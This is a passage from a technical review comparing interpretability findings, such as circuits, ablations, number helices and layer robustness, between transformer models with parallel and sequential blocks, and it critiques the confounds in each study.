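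The team points out a possible loophole in the experiment. MLP 2 might always change the surname's vector in the same way, for example by doubling it, and later MLPs might depend on the doubled version. Cutting the connection would then do damage even if MLP 2 passed on no intermediate result about the athlete.

The team also ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two that both concerned years. This counts against a simple one-step lookup, in which neurons recognize "Michael Jordan" and retrieve every stored fact about him, because the same neurons should then matter for every fact.

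They then considered a two-stage process in which early MLPs turn each full name into a distinctive code, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and later MLPs look up the sport from that code. If the process worked strictly this way, a linear classifier could not read the sport from the early layers. But the classifier's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5.

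Part of that increase came from a single neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its input weights suggest that it partly amplifies what earlier MLPs computed, although it still separated baseball players from others fairly well after the team removed that part of its input. A mixture of the two stages remains possible. The team says it "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup in full.

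The connections between these MLPs exist in both block designs, so the parallel block doesn't force the lookup to spread over five layers. It may affect where the lookup starts, because heads in layers 0 and 1 supply the first name, and MLP 2 is the first MLP in a parallel model that can read from both layers of heads. In a sequential model with the same heads, MLP 1 could read from both.

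## The same tasks compared in parallel and sequential models

Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia circuits described so far are hard to compare because they come from separate studies, which used different prompts, methods and thresholds. Several studies apply the same protocol to both parallel and sequential models. These models still differ in much more than their blocks, so judging the effect of the blocks first requires knowing how much circuits vary among sequential models.

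### How much sequential models differ from one another

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez et al., 2026) tested six sequential models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Each model answered at least 98% correctly. The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched each head's output from the original run into the swapped run. The table gives the three highest-scoring heads in each model. A score of 1 would mean that patching that head alone fully restores the original result.

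| Model | Best head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads do the comparison in Qwen, and that it is spread over many components in Llama and Gemma. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose best head stands out more than Qwen2.5 7B's.

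The claim about Llama depends on a second test, which projected the residual stream onto the two directions in which it varies most. The "yes" and "no" prompts separated only after the layer with the important heads in Qwen, but had already separated two layers before the best head in Llama. However, the stream can contain information outside those two directions, so the Qwen heads may also be passing on something that earlier layers computed.

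In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, all of which are sequential. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. When they used EAP-IG to compute the scores, MLPs made up more than 93% of the circuits in both Gemma models, but at most 41% in Llama 3.2 3B.

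Much of this gap comes from the number of heads. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs and 208 heads, so a circuit with a tenth of its components has 23, all of which could be MLPs. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 MLPs and 672 heads, so a circuit with a tenth of its components has 70, and at most 40% of them could be MLPs.

The circuits differed more between attribution methods than between tasks. Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits for the same task and model shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. If two studies use different methods and find different circuits in Pythia and GPT-2, the methods alone could explain the difference.

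### Four tasks in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B with two sequential models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and "variable binding", in which the model reads which cities two people live in and must then recall one of those cities. Xu chose groups of heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy, which the table gives in percentage points.

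| Task | Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| | induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| | attending to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| | attending to the subject | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Greater-than | attending to the start year | −69 | −1 | −5 |
| | previous-token | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Sequences | attending to the latest item | −38 | −81 | −2 |
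| Variable binding | attending to the correct city | +37 | −27 | −9 |
| | previous-token | −6 | −32 | −38 |

Before any ablation, all three models preferred the correct name in IOI on more than 99% of prompts. Pythia relies heavily on its previous-token heads for this task, while both sequential models do better when theirs are removed. Removing the same heads from Pythia leaves its accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so the damage isn't general.

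The missing same-layer connection does not obviously explain this dependence. In Pythia 160M, a previous-token head feeds the induction head that detects the repeated name, but parallel and sequential models both allow that route. The missing connection also can't explain the result in the 1B model, where ablating the induction heads reduces performance by only one point.

Removing the subject-attending heads, Xu's counterpart of GPT-2's S-inhibition heads, lowers accuracy by almost the same amount in Pythia and OLMo but does not lower it in OLMoE. If the block design determined which heads matter, OLMo should resemble OLMoE rather than Pythia. The heads still affect OLMoE, since removing them reduces the correct name's logit advantage from 3.95 to 0.95.

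OLMo shows a similar effect on the greater-than task. Removing the heads that attend to the start year reduces its preference for later years by 2 logits out of 5, although its accuracy falls by only one point.

Pythia differs from OLMo and OLMoE on greater-than and variable binding as well as IOI. But Pythia 1B has 128 heads and OLMo 1B has 256 narrower ones, so removing five heads takes away twice as large a share of the attention in Pythia as in OLMo. Pythia was also correct on only 49% of the variable-binding prompts before any heads were removed, compared with 79% for OLMo and 91% for OLMoE.

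Ablating the five heads improved Pythia's accuracy on that task by 37 points because four of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever the task. When Xu excluded such heads and ablated five others, Pythia's accuracy fell by 16 points.

Removing the heads that attend to the correct name from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points, which seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers matter throughout the Pythia suite. Removing these heads together with the heads that attend to the subject lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the wrong name slightly more likely than the correct one.

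Xu concludes that Pythia has a second, redundant route to the answer. Self-repair could also explain this, if other heads take over when only the first group is missing. The selection method may also contribute, because it selects heads by where they attend, not by what they write. A head that suppresses names can attend to the same position as one that copies them.

Xu ablated whole heads and no MLPs. Ablating a head in OLMo changes the input to the MLP in the same layer and to all later layers. The experiment measures only the total effect, so it can't show how much OLMo uses its same-layer connections on any of the four tasks.

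### Can GPT-2 Small do IOI?

Xu left GPT-2 Small out of the comparison because it appeared unable to do IOI. The model's top prediction was the correct name on 13% of prompts, and it ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 57%. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who traced the IOI circuit in the same model.

The 57% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test. Xu chose words that are single tokens in the Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE tokenizers but didn't check them against GPT-2's. If GPT-2 splits some of the names, comparing the logits of single tokens would not measure performance on the task correctly.

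Xu suggests that models can reliably solve IOI only at around one billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues' results are also evidence against this, since Pythia 160M did about as well on IOI as much larger Pythia models. Xu also cites name movers as the main mechanism for IOI in GPT-2 Small, which assumes that GPT-2 Small can do the task. The mistake doesn't affect the ablation results for the other three models.

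### Few heads in Qwen2.5, many in Pythia

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. It ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table shows how many ablations this took in models of similar size.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
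|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 36 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Facts its whole family knows | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses it, while every Pythia head has its own set. Venkatesh acknowledges that training data, tokenizer and training recipe also differ, but doesn't mention that Pythia's blocks are parallel and Qwen2.5's are sequential. Qwen2.5 also has SwiGLU MLPs and a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, and any of these differences could contribute.

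Other sequential models weaken the explanation. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, but no head in Gemma stood out on Bhardia and colleagues' number comparisons, so sharing keys and values doesn't always concentrate a task in a few heads.

The counts for the two families may not be in the same unit. Venkatesh points out that ablating a shared set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values, so one ablation could disable six heads.

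The top heads for factual recall suggest that each ablation in Qwen2.5 removed a whole group of heads. The top head is head 7 in the 0.5B model, head 6 in the 1.5B model and head 0 in the 7B model, and each is the first in its group. A ranking would give this result if all the heads in a group had the same score. If so, six ablations in the 1.5B model could remove up to 36 of its 336 heads, or 11%, while the 22 ablations in Pythia 1.4B remove 6% of its 384 heads.

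Some of the Pythia results also depend strongly on the test. Pythia 6.9B needed four ablations on one set of facts and 93 on another. In IOI, the correct name's logit was only 0.41 higher than the incorrect name's in Pythia 1.4B, but 4.00 higher in the smaller Pythia 1B in Xu's test. Pythia 160M did much worse than chance on Venkatesh's induction test, although other studies have found working induction heads in it. Venkatesh tested factual recall by giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer.

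### What ablating layer 0 measures

In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall is in layer 0. Ablating attention in that layer cut factual recall accuracy by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Venkatesh interprets this as a circuit that has collapsed into a single bottleneck.

The harm from ablations in layer 0 could instead be general damage, because every later layer works with what layer 0 writes. The same bottleneck appears in two unrelated tasks, which is some evidence for this explanation. Venkatesh's control ablations in other layers did no harm. They show that layer 0 matters more than those layers, but not that it has a special role in recalling facts.

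The five heads that Xu selected for the sequence task in OLMo were all in layer 0, and removing them reduced the model's accuracy from 81% to 0%. In Xu's control experiments, removing five random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average. Most of the damage therefore came from disrupting layer 0, not from the choice of heads.

Li and Subramani found a similar lack of specificity across whole circuits. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. One could test whether Qwen's bottleneck is specific to factual recall by measuring how much the same ablation harms predictions on ordinary text.

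The block design may make this damage worse in Qwen than in Pythia, because ablating layer 0's attention in Qwen also changes MLP0's output, which can't happen in Pythia. Patching only the route from layer 0's attention to MLP0 in Qwen would show how much of the damage comes through it.

Neither sequential blocks nor grouped-query attention is enough to produce the bottleneck. Qwen2.5 0.5B has both, but ablating its layer 0 attention cut accuracy on facts by only 36%.

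### Addition in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied addition of two numbers from 0 to 99 in two parallel models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and one sequential model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the problems correctly, Pythia 6.9B answered 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0%.

All three models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on circles. A circle with period 10, for example, puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same point, so it encodes the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and call the combination of line and circles a helix.

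"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether the models use a helical representation of numbers to add. During a run on one addition problem, the residual stream at the first number was replaced with the fitted helix's value for the first number of a second problem. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the second problem's answer by up to 7.2, compared with up to 8.3 when the full residual stream was copied from the second problem. The helix fits also worked in Pythia and Llama.

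They then traced the computation through GPT-J, although not through the other two models.

| Step | Components in GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Move the two numbers to the end of the prompt | heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 |
| Combine them into a helix for the sum | MLPs 14 to 18, with help from a few heads |
| Turn that helix into an answer | MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads |

This resembles the Clock algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition. The limit on one-layer parallel models doesn't apply to GPT-J, because its MLPs can read what heads in earlier layers moved to the end of the prompt.

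Kantamneni and Tegmark describe all three models with the sequential equation, which is wrong for GPT-J and Pythia. In GPT-J, head 13 in layer 14 is one of the heads that move the two numbers. Under the sequential equation, MLP 14 could read this head's output, but the first MLP that can read it in GPT-J is MLP 15. Activation patching runs the real model, so the error in the equation doesn't affect the patching results.

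The models differ most clearly at the end of the prompt, where a helix for the sum explains Llama's behaviour less well than GPT-J's or Pythia's. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama also uses other algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are gated (they multiply two functions of the input). But Llama is also the only one of the three with sequential blocks, so the difference could be due to either the gating or the sequential blocks.

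### Removing and swapping layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) compared whole layers instead of circuits. The researchers removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four Pythia and four GPT-2 models, using a million tokens from the Pile. They also tested Phi models, which they describe as sequential, but TransformerLens lists Phi among the parallel designs.

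In both Pythia and GPT-2, removing the first layer ruined the predictions, while removing a middle layer usually did little harm. Swapping two middle layers did even less. Lad and colleagues propose that all the models go through four stages:

- combining neighbouring tokens into words and names
- building up features of the text
- turning those features into candidate predictions
- removing features that no longer help

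The stages are loosely defined, but some of the evidence for them comes from direct measurements. In both families, for instance, early heads attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do. The parallel block doesn't prevent this overall order of processing.

GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact. If the number of serial steps determined the damage, GPT-2 should have been less robust, because removing one of its layers takes out two steps and removing a Pythia layer takes out one.

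Lad and colleagues suggest two other causes of GPT-2's greater robustness. GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. GPT-2 models also tend to have fewer parameters per layer. The second cause can't explain a difference between GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M, which both have 24 layers of the same width. If GPT-2 is more robust in that pair too, dropout, training data, position encoding and block design remain possible causes.

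*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank within the layers of Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, before attention, after attention and after the MLP. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. At the layer where the representations were most compressed, attention raised effective rank by 5% on average and the MLP lowered it by 7%. Both models showed this rise and fall on three question-answering datasets.

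In Qwen, the MLP reads the state after attention, so the second measurement shows how the MLP changes its own input. In Pythia, no component reads that state. The researchers chose to add the attention output first, and adding the MLP output first might have given a different figure for the MLP's effect.

### A replication that rules out the parallel block

In *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, Kim and Kratsios (2026) explicitly addressed the block design in their study of quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. They reduced one layer at a time to 4 bits, measured how much the loss rose, and kept the most sensitive layers at 8 bits.

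They developed the method on Pythia and recognized that its success might depend on Pythia's design, including its parallel blocks, so they repeated the whole procedure on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their sensitivity scores again closely matched independent measurements of the damage, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.98. One of their rules for choosing layers gave the lowest perplexity, or tied for it, in all eight tests.

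The method therefore works without parallel blocks, but this result doesn't show which layers are sensitive. In Qwen2.5 3B, quantizing the most sensitive layer did 65 times as much damage as quantizing the second most sensitive.

If a circuit finding from Pythia also appears in a sequential model, it doesn't depend on the parallel block, however many other differences there are between the models. The helix representation of numbers and the general order of processing both reappear in sequential models. When a finding doesn't reappear, as with Pythia 1B's reliance on previous-token heads, any of the differences between the models could be responsible.

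### Which pair comes closest to a fair test

The table lists the other differences between each parallel model and the sequential model beside it. "Attention" refers to whether heads share keys and values, and "shape" refers to the numbers of layers and heads.

| Pair | Compared by | Attention | MLP type | Normalization | Positions | Training data | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B | Xu | same | different | similar | same | different | same layers, different heads |
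| Pythia 1.4B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Venkatesh | different | different | different | same | different | different |
| Pythia 2.8B, Qwen2.5 7B | *How Language Models Compress and Compare* | different | different | different | same | different | different |
| Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Kantamneni and Tegmark | different | different | different | same | different | same |
| Pythia 410M, GPT-2 Medium | Lad and colleagues | same | same | same | different | different | same |
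| Pythia 160M, OPT-125M | – | same | different | same | different | partly the same | same |
| Pythia 160M, GPT-Neo 125M | – | same | same | same | different | same | same |

The tokenizers differ in every pair, although Xu limited the effect by using words that are single tokens in all the models compared.

The last two pairs are among the "equivalent" models that Biderman and colleagues list. They call two models equivalent if they have the same architecture and the same number of parameters outside the embeddings, but this definition doesn't account for the difference in blocks. The list also pairs Pythia 1.4B with GPT-Neo 1.3B and Pythia 2.8B with GPT-Neo 2.7B, so a researcher could repeat a comparison at three sizes.

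GPT-Neo comes closest to a fair test because only its position encoding differs in the table. Besides the tokenizer, the two models differ in these ways:

- GPT-Neo adds learned position vectors to its embeddings, so its MLP0 can read a token's position as well as the output of layer 0's heads.
- Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while GPT-Neo uses one matrix for both.
- The Pythia team trained its smaller models with batches four to eight times the usual size.
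- Every second layer of GPT-Neo attends only to the last 256 tokens. This makes no difference on IOI or greater-than prompts, which are much shorter.

No published study appears to have traced the same circuit in a Pythia model and its GPT-Neo counterpart. Greater-than would be a good first task, because three of the edges in GPT-2 Small's circuit run from a head to the MLP in the same layer. Path patching could show whether GPT-Neo 125M also uses such edges, and whether Pythia 160M uses edges to later MLPs instead.

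An even closer comparison would use the pairs of models that researchers have trained identically except for whether the block is parallel or sequential. So far, the studies that trained these pairs have reported only loss and benchmark scores.
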